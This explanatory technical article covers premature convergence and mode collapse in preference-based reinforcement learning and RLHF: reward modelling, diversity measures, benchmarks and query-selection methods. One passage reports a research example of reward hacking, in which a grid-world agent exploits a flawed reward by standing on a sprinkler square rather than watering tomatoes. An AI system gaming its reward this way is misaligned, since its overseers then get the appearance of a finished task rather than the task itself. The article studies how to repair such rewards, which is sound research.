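# Premature convergence in preference-based reinforcement learning: why policies become narrow and how to detect and prevent it

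## Learning from comparisons and the two ways a policy ends up too narrow

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, for what it does. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to increase the total reward. This works only if someone can write the reward down, and for many tasks nobody can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is not clear how to express good work as a function of the robot's sensor readings, though people can often recognise behaviour that they could neither specify nor demonstrate.

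Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) replaces the hand-written reward with comparisons. A person picks the better of two examples of behaviour, and the training procedure infers what to reward from many such choices. When the policy is a language model and people compare its responses, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A policy trained on comparisons can end up with one behavior where people would have welcomed several, or with a mediocre behavior when the same people would have preferred another that was within reach. The second outcome is premature convergence, and it happens when the agent never tries the better behavior or nobody compares it with the alternatives.

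### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues ran the loop as three processes side by side. In the first, the policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward predicted by the current reward model, a neural network that maps the agent's observations and actions to a number. In the second, the program cuts pairs of short segments from recordings of the policy's behaviour and shows each pair, called a query, to a person. The person picks the segment they prefer, calls a tie, or declines to compare, in which case the program discards the pair. In the third, supervised learning refits the reward model to all the answers so far. The policy trains on the updated rewards, and its new behaviour supplies the next pairs.

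The procedure takes little human time. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer each query. With about 700 answers, the agents performed almost as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 queries, which took less than an hour of human time. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, so the reward model has to extrapolate from a small sample of behaviour that comes from the policy being trained.

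To turn choices into numbers, the method assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the rewards that the model assigns to segments A and B, summed over their steps. The probability that a person prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

Equal rewards give 50%. A difference of 1 in favour of A means a 73% chance that the person prefers A, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Training chooses the reward model that minimises the cross-entropy loss over the database $D$ of answers,

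$$L = -\sum_{D} \big[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\big],$$

where $\mu_A$ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B and ½ for a tie, and $\mu_B = 1 - \mu_A$. With a predicted difference of 1, an answer for A adds 0.31 to the loss and an answer for B adds 1.31, so surprising answers pull hardest on the fit. Only differences enter the formula, which leaves the zero point of the reward arbitrary.

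The Bradley–Terry model treats people's choices as partly random, which can help comparisons identify the policy with the higher average reward. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, described one policy that earns a reward of 1 in a tenth of its runs and nothing otherwise, and another that always earns 0.01. The risky policy earns ten times as much on average, but a judge who always picks the run with the higher reward will choose the safe policy nine times in ten. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the risky policy wins about 52% of the comparisons, because the judge is almost indifferent between 0 and 0.01 but clearly prefers 1 to 0.01. Xu and colleagues also proved that with noiseless comparisons three policies can beat one another in a cycle, so that none is best. Calling one policy "better" therefore requires an assumption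 that links comparisons to reward. They assume that the policy with the higher expected reward wins more than half the time, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in expected reward.

### Origins

The loop predates its use with deep networks. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) tested it on a simulated robot in a maze and on two simulated robots that interacted. The robot demonstrated a policy, and an expert (in the experiments, a fixed rule) ranked it against earlier ones. The algorithm then fitted an estimate of a policy's value to the rankings and used that estimate to find the next candidate. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011), from the same conference, presented a similar approach that ranks the actions available in a given state instead of whole policies.

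Narrow search was already a concern in this early work. Akrour and colleagues estimated a policy's value as a weighted sum over the sensor and motor states the robot passed through. States that no demonstration had reached had weight zero, so discovering new ones did not raise a policy's estimated value. The researchers therefore added a diversity term, the distance between a candidate and the most similar policy already demonstrated. In the maze, the robot reached its goal after 39 demonstrations on average with this method, compared with 140 for a search that used the expert's rankings directly, without the learned estimate. A search for novelty alone did worse than both. On a grid of sixteen squares, however, novelty alone found an optimal policy after about 20 demonstrations, compared with about 30 for their method. An agent can find the best behaviour in a small space just by trying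 new things, but the maze result suggests that this does not work in larger spaces.

A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) replaced the diversity term with a score based on what the expert might want. Many value estimates fit the rankings collected so far. The algorithm scores each candidate policy by taking its value or that of the best earlier demonstration, whichever is higher, and approximating the average across all these estimates. A candidate can therefore score well if it has a high value under some of the estimates, even if it has a low value under the best-fitting one. On two standard simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and dosing a cancer drug, the method needed about fifteen rankings to match an algorithm that started with an expert's demonstration.

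Christiano and colleagues then scaled the approach to deep networks. They asked people to compare short clips instead of whole runs, and gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. They chose queries on which several reward models disagreed, but their policy maximised the predicted reward with no separate term for novelty, so it explored only through its own randomness. In the robotics tasks, they had to adjust the setting that controls this randomness because the algorithm could explore too little while the reward kept changing.

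### The language-model version

The pipeline for language models, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe following earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues, begins with a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers fine-tune it on high-quality examples, and the result is the reference policy. They sample two responses to each prompt, ask people which is better and fit a reward model with the loss above. Then they look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

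$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response and $r$ the learned reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy moves its weight to responses that the reference policy seldom gives. The number β sets the price of moving away. One reason to charge that price is that the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from.

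This problem has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt one can rewrite the whole objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ merely makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when the two distributions coincide, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. In words, it is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β.

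The odds between two responses under $\pi^*$ are therefore their odds under the reference policy times $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. Two responses with equal reward keep their original odds. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its odds grow by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty maintains the diversity of the responses and prevents mode collapse, the concentration of the policy on one or a few of several good kinds of output. According to the formula, this is true only when β is large relative to the differences in reward. When β is small, $\pi^*$ is itself concentrated, so even perfect optimisation produces a narrow policy.

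The same holds without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves the formula for the reward, substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. *FestDPO* (2026), which adapts DPO to generators that produce their output in a few steps, starts from the same derivation and restates that DPO and the penalised objective have the same optimal policy under the Bradley–Terry model.

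### Failure of search and failure of target

A policy can become too narrow through two failures that have different causes, though writers often conflate them. In a failure of search, the person comparing behaviours would have preferred another one, but training never found it or never showed it to them. In a failure of target, the procedure reduces several good behaviours, or the wishes of several groups, to one, which can happen even with complete data and exact optimisation.

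Search fails because the policy mostly produces behaviour that the reward model already rates highly, so people mostly compare behaviour of that kind. Their answers make the reward model more accurate for that behaviour, but its ratings of other behaviour remain guesses. If it rates an unfamiliar behaviour too low, no comparison corrects the error. Christiano and colleagues saw an extreme case when they collected all their queries at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, because the policy later moved into situations that the early clips did not include. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

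A language model can also miss a good response simply because it rarely samples it. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent answer to some prompt once in a million samples. Ten thousand pairs of responses to that prompt would include it with a probability of about 2%, so the reward model will most likely have no comparison that involves it and will have to score it by its similarity to other answers. Xu and colleagues address the robotic version of this problem with an algorithm that sets up an artificial reward for reaching each state in turn, then runs comparisons from the states it reaches. Their guarantees, which they describe as the first for PbRL to hold after a finite number of steps, depend on this method. It is feasible when one can list the states, but much less so for text.

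A failure of target can occur even when no data is missing. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and 60% of people firmly prefer the first while 40% firmly prefer the second. A reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons will recover this split exactly, as a reward difference of 0.41. With β at 0.1, the best policy then gives the first answer about 98% of the time. The minority's choice almost disappears even though the comparisons were accurate and both answers were explored. This outcome is known as preference collapse. A policy can also become narrow when there is only one judge. If two routes through a maze are equally good, a policy that always takes the left one earns the same reward as a policy that alternates, so an objective based only on expected reward does not favor keeping both.

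The two failures therefore need different remedies. Wider exploration would not help the 40%, because both answers were in the data from the start, and a gentler objective will not reveal a route that no agent has taken. A paper's wording can obscure which failure it studied. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025), which named the "preference exploration problem", describes policies that "capture only a narrow subset of human preferences", but its experiments use one hidden reward per task and so concern search. To tell the failures apart, one can ask whether more comparisons from the same people, over a wider range of behaviour, would change the policy that training aims at. They would in the Pong case but not in the 60–40 case.

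Sometimes a narrow policy is what developers want, because preference training is meant to select some behaviours from the many that a model has absorbed. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers may want a language model to be aware of it, but do not want the model to assert it in half of its answers. So a count of distinct outputs cannot by itself show that training went wrong. There must also be evidence that the people whose preferences were supposed to count would judge a behaviour the policy lacks to be at least as good as the one it kept.

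## Measuring whether the search has been wide enough

A failure of search is hard to detect during training because the data a developer would inspect doesn't include the better behaviour. The predicted reward can rise and the reward model can fit the answers well while the policy settles on a second-best option. Researchers therefore test their methods mostly on tasks with a known reward, which they hide from the algorithm, and check how much of it the policy earns. Measures based on the queries, the reward model or the policy's outputs can work without a known reward, but each detects only part of the problem.

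### Simulated teachers and true return

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark in which a program, the simulated teacher, answers the queries instead of a person. In its four simulated tasks, a two-legged and a four-legged robot learn to walk, and a robot arm learns to press a button and to sweep an object into a hole. Each task has a hand-written reward that is hidden from the algorithm. The teacher uses this reward to answer the queries, and the researchers use it to compute the policy's true return, the total hidden reward that it earns. For the walking tasks, they divide the true return by the return of an agent trained directly on the hidden reward, so a score of 1 means that the policy learned from comparisons earned as much as that agent. For the arm tasks, they use the success rate.

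True return reflects any failure that reduces reward, but not its cause. A policy may score 0.6 because the better behaviour never appeared in a query, because the teacher answered wrongly, or because the reinforcement learning algorithm needed more time. A score of 1 does not prove that the search was wide either, since the reference agent may have settled on the same inferior behaviour. Theorists avoid this problem by using regret, the reward lost relative to the best possible policy, but computing it requires knowing that policy's return. True return also cannot show whether a policy has learned only one of two gaits that earn the same reward.

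The simplest of the six teachers, the oracle, always picks the segment with the higher hidden reward. The other five each add one flaw:

- The stochastic teacher chooses at random with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model.
- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The myopic teacher discounts earlier steps by a factor of 0.9 each, so a step 20 before the end of the clip counts for only 12% as much as the last one.
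- The skipping teacher discards a query when neither segment earns enough.
- The equal teacher calls a tie when the two segments earn almost the same.

The equal teacher treats two segments as "almost the same" when their total rewards differ by less than a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a segment of that length. Suppose the policy earns 500 in an episode of 1,000 steps. It then earns 25 on average over a segment of 50 steps, so the teacher calls a tie when two such segments differ by less than 2.5.

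Driss and colleagues changed this rule, although they credit it to B-Pref. Their teacher answers at random when

$$|R_1 - R_2| < \varepsilon \cdot \max(R_1, R_2),$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the true returns of the two segments and ε is the similarity threshold. (In B-Pref, the letter ε stands for the probability of a mistaken answer.) With ε at 0.1, returns of 100 and 92 lead to a coin toss, while returns of 100 and 85 lead to the correct answer. The rule presupposes positive returns: if both are negative, so is the right-hand side, and the teacher never guesses.

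A coin toss and a recorded tie have the same average effect on the reward model's loss. In a small set of answers they differ, because half of the coin tosses label the worse segment as better. Experiments suggest that this difference matters. On the four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues got better policies from the teachers that called ties or skipped queries than from the oracle. Driss and colleagues compared their method, PB², with query–policy alignment (QPA), which takes its queries from the current policy's recent behaviour. The two methods did about equally well across the walking tasks when the teacher never guessed. With ε at 0.1, PB² reached a return of about 750 on the two-legged walker and QPA about 400. Much of PB²'s advantage on that task therefore depends on a teacher who guesses. People who can call a tie or skip a query, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors could, may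 not do as much damage as the coin tosses.

Simulated teachers leave out several features of human feedback. They compare clips by reward, while people compare the movements they see. A trot and a hop may earn the same return but look so different that a person can easily prefer one, while two clips of the same trot may differ in return for reasons nobody can see. The hidden reward is also fixed from the start, whereas a person who sees an unexpected behaviour may realise that they care about something new. A single hidden reward also cannot represent people who disagree, which would require separate scores by group. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that none of the flaws they simulate may match real behaviour on its own, and suggest combining them, but someone would still have to find out which combination resembles people.

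B-Pref, the field's common benchmark, also leaves out many of the tasks where a narrow search would do the most harm. Its tasks give dense rewards, so the teacher can judge at every step how well the agent is doing. Lee and colleagues excluded sparse rewards, which arrive only when the agent achieves something, partly because these raise exploration problems of their own.

### Repeated runs

A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a quite different policy would do better. The most direct test for one is to train several times with the same feedback budget but different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). If some runs reach a high return and others stop well below it, the weaker runs missed better behaviour that could be learned with that much feedback.

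Averages can hide runs that get stuck. Lee and colleagues ran each setting ten times, and their main charts show the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of the runs before averaging. This keeps outliers from distorting a comparison of algorithms, but if two runs in ten get stuck, it drops both. A plot of every run's final return would show them.

Driss and colleagues report means and standard deviations over five runs of two navigation tasks. In the simpler task, moving to a goal on a plane, QPA's average return was −406 after four queries (standard deviation 165) and −112 after ten (standard deviation 24). We would expect the wider early spread if early returns depended on which behaviours the first few queries happened to include. But five runs are few, and we can't tell from a standard deviation whether the runs split into a trapped group and a successful group or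 were just generally scattered.

Runs can agree closely even when all of them are far from what the method can achieve, so agreement alone is not reassuring. In the other task, a maze, PB² had the lowest average return of the five methods after eight queries, 18.9, and also the smallest standard deviation, 3.6. With 20 queries it averaged 146, the highest of the five. Runs with different seeds also share the algorithm and the network design, so they may all miss the same behaviors. A different search method is therefore a stronger test than another seed.

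Driss and colleagues give an example of this in which QPA and PB² started from the same four queries and answers. The two methods learned similar reward models that favoured the upper left of the plane. After 20 queries, QPA was still in that region, while PB² had found a way to the goal. Luck in the first answers does not explain the difference, since both methods had the same ones. This is a single illustrated case, so it does not show how often the trap occurs.

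The same test can use people's judgements instead of a hidden reward. Researchers would train several policies separately, each with the same number of human answers, and then ask people to compare clips of the finished policies. If people consistently prefer one policy's behaviour, the other runs converged prematurely. The drawback is that every run needs its own set of human answers.

### Coverage of the queries

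A cheaper approach is to check how much of the possible behaviour the queries included. On a grid of sixteen squares one can simply count the squares that appear. For a robot with continuous joint angles, one can divide the range of positions into cells or measure how far apart the visited states lie. PEBBLE, one of the algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested, does the latter before it asks any queries. It rewards the agent for reaching states far from their nearest neighbours among those already visited,

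$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert,$$

where $s^k$ is the k-th nearest visited state. Averaged over all states, this quantity rises with the entropy of the states, a measure of how widely the agent has ranged. Computed over the clips shown to a teacher, it would reveal queries that all come from one small region.

A count of visited states can mislead because it does not distinguish relevant from irrelevant states. A robot that flails on the floor in a thousand poses covers many states without showing a second way of walking. Counting types of behaviour would be closer to what matters, but someone must first decide what the types are. Reporting coverage as a share of what was reachable also requires knowing everything that was reachable, which nobody does outside small grid environments.

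A behaviour can also appear in the queries without ever being compared with the leading candidate. Suppose a robot can take four routes, A to D, and a consistent judge ranks them without ties. There are 24 possible rankings. If the judge has preferred A to B, 12 rankings remain, and A comes first in 6 of them. A hundred more comparisons of A with B would change neither number. Comparing C with D would mean that every route had appeared in the data, but A would still come first in only half of the remaining rankings. If the judge instead compares A with C and prefers A, 8 rankings remain, and A comes first in 6. If the judge then prefers A to D as well, A comes first in all 6 that remain. The share of remaining rankings in which the chosen policy comes first is therefore a reasonable measure of whether the comparisons have shown it to be the best. This share can be computed here because there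 are few routes. For a neural reward model, the set of reward functions that fit the answers is vast, and the result depends on how they are weighted.

The term "preference space" refers to both the behaviours and the reward functions that still fit the answers. Driss and colleagues claim that PB² covers more of this space, and support the claim with returns and plots of trajectories. They also train a classifier to guess which of their policies produced a given state, but its accuracy measures how distinct those policies are from one another and does not show which behaviours all of them lack. B-Pref does not score coverage. Neither work offers an accepted measure of preference-space coverage, so anyone who claims that one method covers more than another needs to define coverage and measure it.

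The share of queries too similar to judge is easier to obtain, since one can count a simulated teacher's ties and a person can press a button to report one. A rising share may mean that the policy has become so uniform that every pair of clips looks alike. But Lee and colleagues found that the share does not track performance. In their tests with the equal teacher on the four-legged robot with 2,000 queries, picking the pairs about which the reward model was most uncertain produced more ties than other schemes and also higher returns. They suggest that uncertain pairs carry more information. A tie on a pair that the model could not rank still shows that the two segments are worth about the same. The meaning of a rising share therefore depends on how the pairs were chosen. If they were drawn at random from the policy's recent behaviour, that behaviour has become less varied, at least in reward.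 The selection rule may be the reason for the increase if the pairs were chosen for their uncertainty.

### Accuracy on behaviour the policy avoids

Lee and colleagues plotted the learned and true rewards over time and found them reasonably well aligned, but they used episodes from the policy trained on that learned reward. The plots therefore test the reward model only on behaviour the policy had adopted. If the model underrated a better behaviour, the plots would not show it, because that behaviour would not occur in those episodes.

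To check whether the reward model is accurate outside the current policy's range, one can hold out two groups of comparisons from its training. The first contains pairs from the current policy, and the second contains behaviour from other sources, such as early versions of the policy, other seeds or random exploration. If the model correctly predicts 90% of the answers in the first group but only 55% in the second, its ratings outside the policy's range are little better than guesses. The extra answers use up part of the labelling budget if they come from people, but not if they come from a simulated teacher.

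An overall accuracy percentage still mixes harmless errors with harmful ones. Misjudging which of two falls is worse makes little difference. If the reward model overrates an unfamiliar behaviour, the policy will tend to try it, and new comparisons can correct the rating. The harmful error is to rate a good unfamiliar behaviour below the policy's own, because the policy then tends not to try it and no comparison corrects the rating. The most useful comparisons are therefore between the current policy's behaviour and behaviour from other sources, and the most useful measure is how often the judge prefers the other behaviour when the model does not. This test still covers only the alternatives that someone thought to include.

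### Entropy and the effective number of behaviours

Developers can monitor the policy itself without any new answers. The usual measure is its entropy. If the policy shows behaviour $i$ with probability $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of behaviours, the number of equally likely behaviours that would have the same entropy. Four equally likely behaviours have an entropy of 1.386 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and an effective number of 4. A policy with 97% on one behaviour and 1% on each of three others has

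$$H = -0.97\log 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01 \log 0.01 \approx 0.168 \text{ nats},$$

an effective number of about 1.2. It can still produce all four, but in practice it is close to a policy with one. Ten samples from it would show nothing but the main behaviour 74% of the time.

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its choices, not how widely training searched. Entropy can be low after a wide search if the policy tried a thousand behaviours and rightly kept the one people strongly preferred. It can be higher after a narrow search if the policy chooses evenly among four mediocre behaviours because it never tried any others. The effective number of behaviours also depends on what counts as one behaviour. If a language model gives four equally likely paraphrases of a single answer, the effective number is 4 when each wording counts separately and 1 when only the meaning counts.

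### Constant entropy and shrinking variety in image models

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, describe a case in which the entropy that developers can compute does not move at all while the outputs become visibly more alike. They studied flow-matching models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and transforming it in many small steps. During reinforcement learning, each step moves to a point that the network predicts and adds Gaussian noise of a preset size $\sigma_t$. If $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\Delta t$ the length of a step, the entropy of that step is

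$$H_t = \frac{d}{2}\log\big(2\pi e\,\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t\big).$$

The network's parameters do not appear in this formula. Training changes where each step is centred but not how widely the noise scatters around that centre, so the entropy stays the same even if the model learns to turn every starting noise into nearly the same portrait. The entropy of the finished images would be a more useful measure, but it is intractable to compute. A robot policy that adds noise of a fixed size to its actions would have the same problem. Language models differ because training changes the probabilities of the words themselves, so their entropy can fall.

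Tan and colleagues trained the image model FLUX.dev on 37,523 prompts with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for such models. The reward came from PickScore, a network that predicts which images people prefer. They then generated 100 images for each of 85 test prompts and measured how much the images differed, using DINO and CLIP, two networks that turn an image into a list of visual features. One measure is the distance between the features of different images. Another, the Vendi score, is the effective number of distinct images, calculated from their similarities.

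| Model | PickScore | Distance (DINO) | Vendi score (DINO) | Vendi score (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.dev before training | 0.226 | 0.70 | 5.14 | 2.61 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 0.54 | 2.82 | 1.69 |
| with a KL penalty | 0.233 | 0.61 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
| with a bonus for step entropy | 0.240 | 0.53 | 2.74 | 1.74 |
| with a small bonus for perceptual entropy | 0.240 | 0.66 | 4.10 | 2.71 |
| with a larger bonus for perceptual entropy | 0.235 | 0.78 | 6.41 | 6.73 |

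Preference training raised the PickScore but cut the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct images, by 45% when computed from DINO features. A bonus for step entropy did not prevent this, as expected, since training cannot change step entropy. Tan and colleagues therefore proposed perceptual entropy, which converts the image at each step into visual features and measures how far these scatter around the features of the predicted image. They added it to the reward with a weight of 0.05 or 0.10. With the smaller weight, the model kept most of the gain in PickScore and recovered more than half of the loss in the DINO-based Vendi score.

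The bonus in the table uses features from PickScore's own network, so the DINO columns are a fairly independent check that the variety is real, though not that people want all of it. The larger weight made the images more varied than they were before preference training, but it reduced PickScore.

The measured loss of variety also depends on the features used. Flow-GRPO reduced the Vendi score by 45% with DINO features, by 35% with CLIP features, and by only 5%, from 1.15 to 1.09, with PickScore features. The original images were already nearly identical in PickScore's features, so the score had little room to fall. A network trained to predict preferences may be poor at measuring differences that do not affect its ratings.

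### Counting answers that differ in meaning

Older measures of diversity in text compare words. Self-BLEU, for example, measures how many words and phrases a model's responses to the same prompt share. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses Self-BLEU to measure variation in wording and NoveltyBench to measure differences in meaning. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) found in *NoveltyBench* that BLEU and similar scores diverge from human judgements of whether two responses are equivalent.

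Their benchmark has 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers. The researchers wrote 100 of them, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa", and took 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. A model answers each prompt ten times independently. Two answers count as equivalent unless a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different names are equivalent. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this standard and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. A program goes through the ten answers in order and uses the classifier to compare each with a random member of every existing group. It adds the answer to the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The score, called distinct-10, is the number of groups.

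A policy split evenly between four meanings would score 3.8 on average, and the 97% policy from the example above would score 1.3. Real scores are less exact because the classifier makes mistakes. On the 100 held-out test pairs, it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. Its errors can raise the score of a very repetitive model. If it wrongly separated a fifth of equivalent pairs, independently each time, ten equivalent answers would count as about two. Differences between models near the bottom of the scale therefore deserve little weight.

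Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 distinct answers out of ten, Gemini 2.0 Pro 2.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8. The smallest models scored highest, with 6.7 for Llama 3.2 1B and 5.7 for Gemma 2 2B. Larger models within a family tended to give fewer distinct answers, but Llama 3.1 405B scored 3.2 and the smaller Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.5.

Some of the small models' varied answers are bad, so a second score, utility, also accounts for quality. It rates each answer from 1 to 10, gives zero to an answer equivalent to an earlier one, and assumes an 80% chance each time that the user asks for another answer. A model that repeats one perfect answer ten times scores 2.2 out of 10. Llama 3.2 1B scored only 2.8 despite its many distinct answers, compared with 4.6 for Gemma 2 2B and 3.3 for GPT-4o.

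More recent work uses the benchmark mainly to test remedies or compare measures. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) reports that a technique that changes the model's context raised GPT-4o mini's distinct score by 28%. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) found a weak negative correlation (−0.32) between models' scores on NoveltyBench and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was −0.59 for Hivemind, which measures repetition by the distance between numerical representations of the answers. The apparent conflict between ability and variety thus depends partly on how one measures variety.

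Creativity tests that score a single response are no substitute for measuring variety across samples. Schapiro and colleagues found that none of the word-association tests they examined significantly predicted that variety. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on a test that asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible, yet it used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked models to describe an alien creature and counted how many of ten features departed from those of animals on Earth. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra 4.4, but a model that described the same strange creature every time could score just as well. Scores also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, with Astra scoring 3.1 on the plain request and 9.6 when told to make the creature as different from Earth's as possible.

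One limitation of NoveltyBench, according to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), is that its prompts are simple by design and often produce short answers with little room to vary. *GENIE* (2026) examined several measures of creativity, diversity and novelty in stories and found that they either picked up irrelevant properties or reacted to changes of wording. Zhang and colleagues also leave open how much variety users want. Someone who asks for a die roll needs answers that vary, but someone who asks which car to buy may prefer a consistent answer.

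The researchers also used the 100 prompts they had written to compare three of the models with eight people from their own institution. When sampled independently, the models gave less varied answers than the people, and a system prompt asking for novel answers helped only a little. When the researchers left the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, all three models gave answers about as varied as the people's. A low count from repeated sampling therefore does not show that a model cannot produce good alternatives.

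## Choosing which behaviours people compare

The choice of queries determines which of the reward model's errors people's answers can correct. Researchers have tried to keep the search from narrowing by widening the pool of recorded behaviour that queries come from, changing the rule that picks pairs from it, and changing how the reward model learns from the answers.

### How the loop traps itself

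Suppose a four-legged robot shuffles along in 90% of its segments, for a true return of about 5. It falls in 9% of them, for a return of 1, and breaks into a trot in the remaining 1%, for a return of 8. A simulated teacher with a similarity threshold ε of 0.1 answers the queries. In the first session the program draws 12 queries, or 24 segments, at random. The probability that they include at least one trot is

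$$1 - 0.99^{24} \approx 0.21,$$

so in about four runs out of five the teacher never sees one.

On average, about 10 of the 12 queries pair one shuffle with another. If their returns are 5.0 and 5.1, the difference of 0.1 is below the threshold of 0.1 × 5.1 = 0.51, so the teacher answers at random. About two queries pair a shuffle with a fall, and the teacher prefers the shuffle. The reward model therefore learns that shuffling is better than falling. If none of the queries included a trot, the model can rate trotting only by how closely it resembles the other movements. A trot briefly lifts the feet and tips the body, as a fall does, so the model may well rate it low.

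After training on these rewards, the policy falls less often, but it also trots less often, say in 0.1% of segments. The next 12 queries have only a 2.4% chance of including a trot. Nearly all of them pair two shuffles, so most of the answers are noise, and the learned reward doesn't favour a different gait. A 95% chance of including a trot now takes about 1,500 queries, up from 149 before the first session. If the rate stays at 0.1%, 63% of runs will have no trot in any of their 120 queries over ten sessions. Letting people call a tie would keep the random answers out of the data, but it wouldn't supply the missing trot.

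Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, report an example from a small grid world in which an agent should water all the tomatoes. The hand-written reward is flawed because the tomatoes look watered whenever the agent stands on the sprinkler square, even though they are not. The researchers tested a method by Cao and colleagues that learns a correction to such a reward from comparisons. The first policy headed straight for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. When a simulated teacher compared runs of this policy, it always preferred those that visited more of the three. The correction therefore raised the reward around these tomatoes, so the next policy went to the same place and left the tomatoes in the top half of the grid unvisited.

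All the pairs compared in this experiment came from runs in the same part of the grid. The method selected the pairs about which its reward models were least certain, but no selection rule could have found a run that went elsewhere, because there were none. A shortage of answers was not the cause, since each round added 361 comparisons.

### Varied behaviour before the first query

PEBBLE, a method by Lee and colleagues, widens the range of behaviours people can compare by starting with an exploration phase that rewards the agent only for novelty. It stores every step in a replay buffer, a record of the agent's experience, and later selects the segments that people compare from this buffer. Each time PEBBLE refits the reward model, it also recalculates the rewards of all stored steps, so the policy can learn from old behaviour under the new reward.

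Without the exploration phase, the first clips would show an untrained robot twitching on the ground, and the teacher would have little reason to prefer one clip over another. Exploration can also bring rare behaviour into the first queries. If it raised the share of trots in the example from 1% to 5%, the probability that the first 12 queries include at least one trot would rise from 21% to 71%.

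However, the novelty reward doesn't depend on what people want, so the robot also earns it for every new way of lying on the floor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added this kind of pre-training to a standard PbRL method in four simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, dosing insulin, controlling self-driving cars on a motorway, and the tomato grid. In all but the traffic task, early results were still worse than with their own method, which compares the agent's behaviour with that of a policy supplied in advance. They suspect that wide coverage helps little when most of what an agent can do is harmful. For example, most ways of dosing insulin make a patient ill, and comparing two harmful ones reveals little about good treatment.

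### Pairs on which the reward models disagree

A program can look for the pairs whose answers would be most informative instead of drawing pairs at random. Disagreement sampling, which Christiano and colleagues used and PEBBLE adopted, does this with a reward ensemble, which is several reward models trained on the same answers. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual version, in which three reward models start from different random parameters. The program draws a large batch of candidate pairs from the buffer, and each model predicts the probability that the teacher will prefer one segment to the other. The program then asks the teacher about the pairs for which the predictions vary most.

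The variance of the networks' predictions distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. If all three networks predict 50% for a pair of shuffles, they rate the two segments as about equally good. The variance is zero, so the program skips the pair. If they predict 20%, 50% and 80% for a shuffle and a trot, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.06. A person's answer would show which network is closest to the truth.

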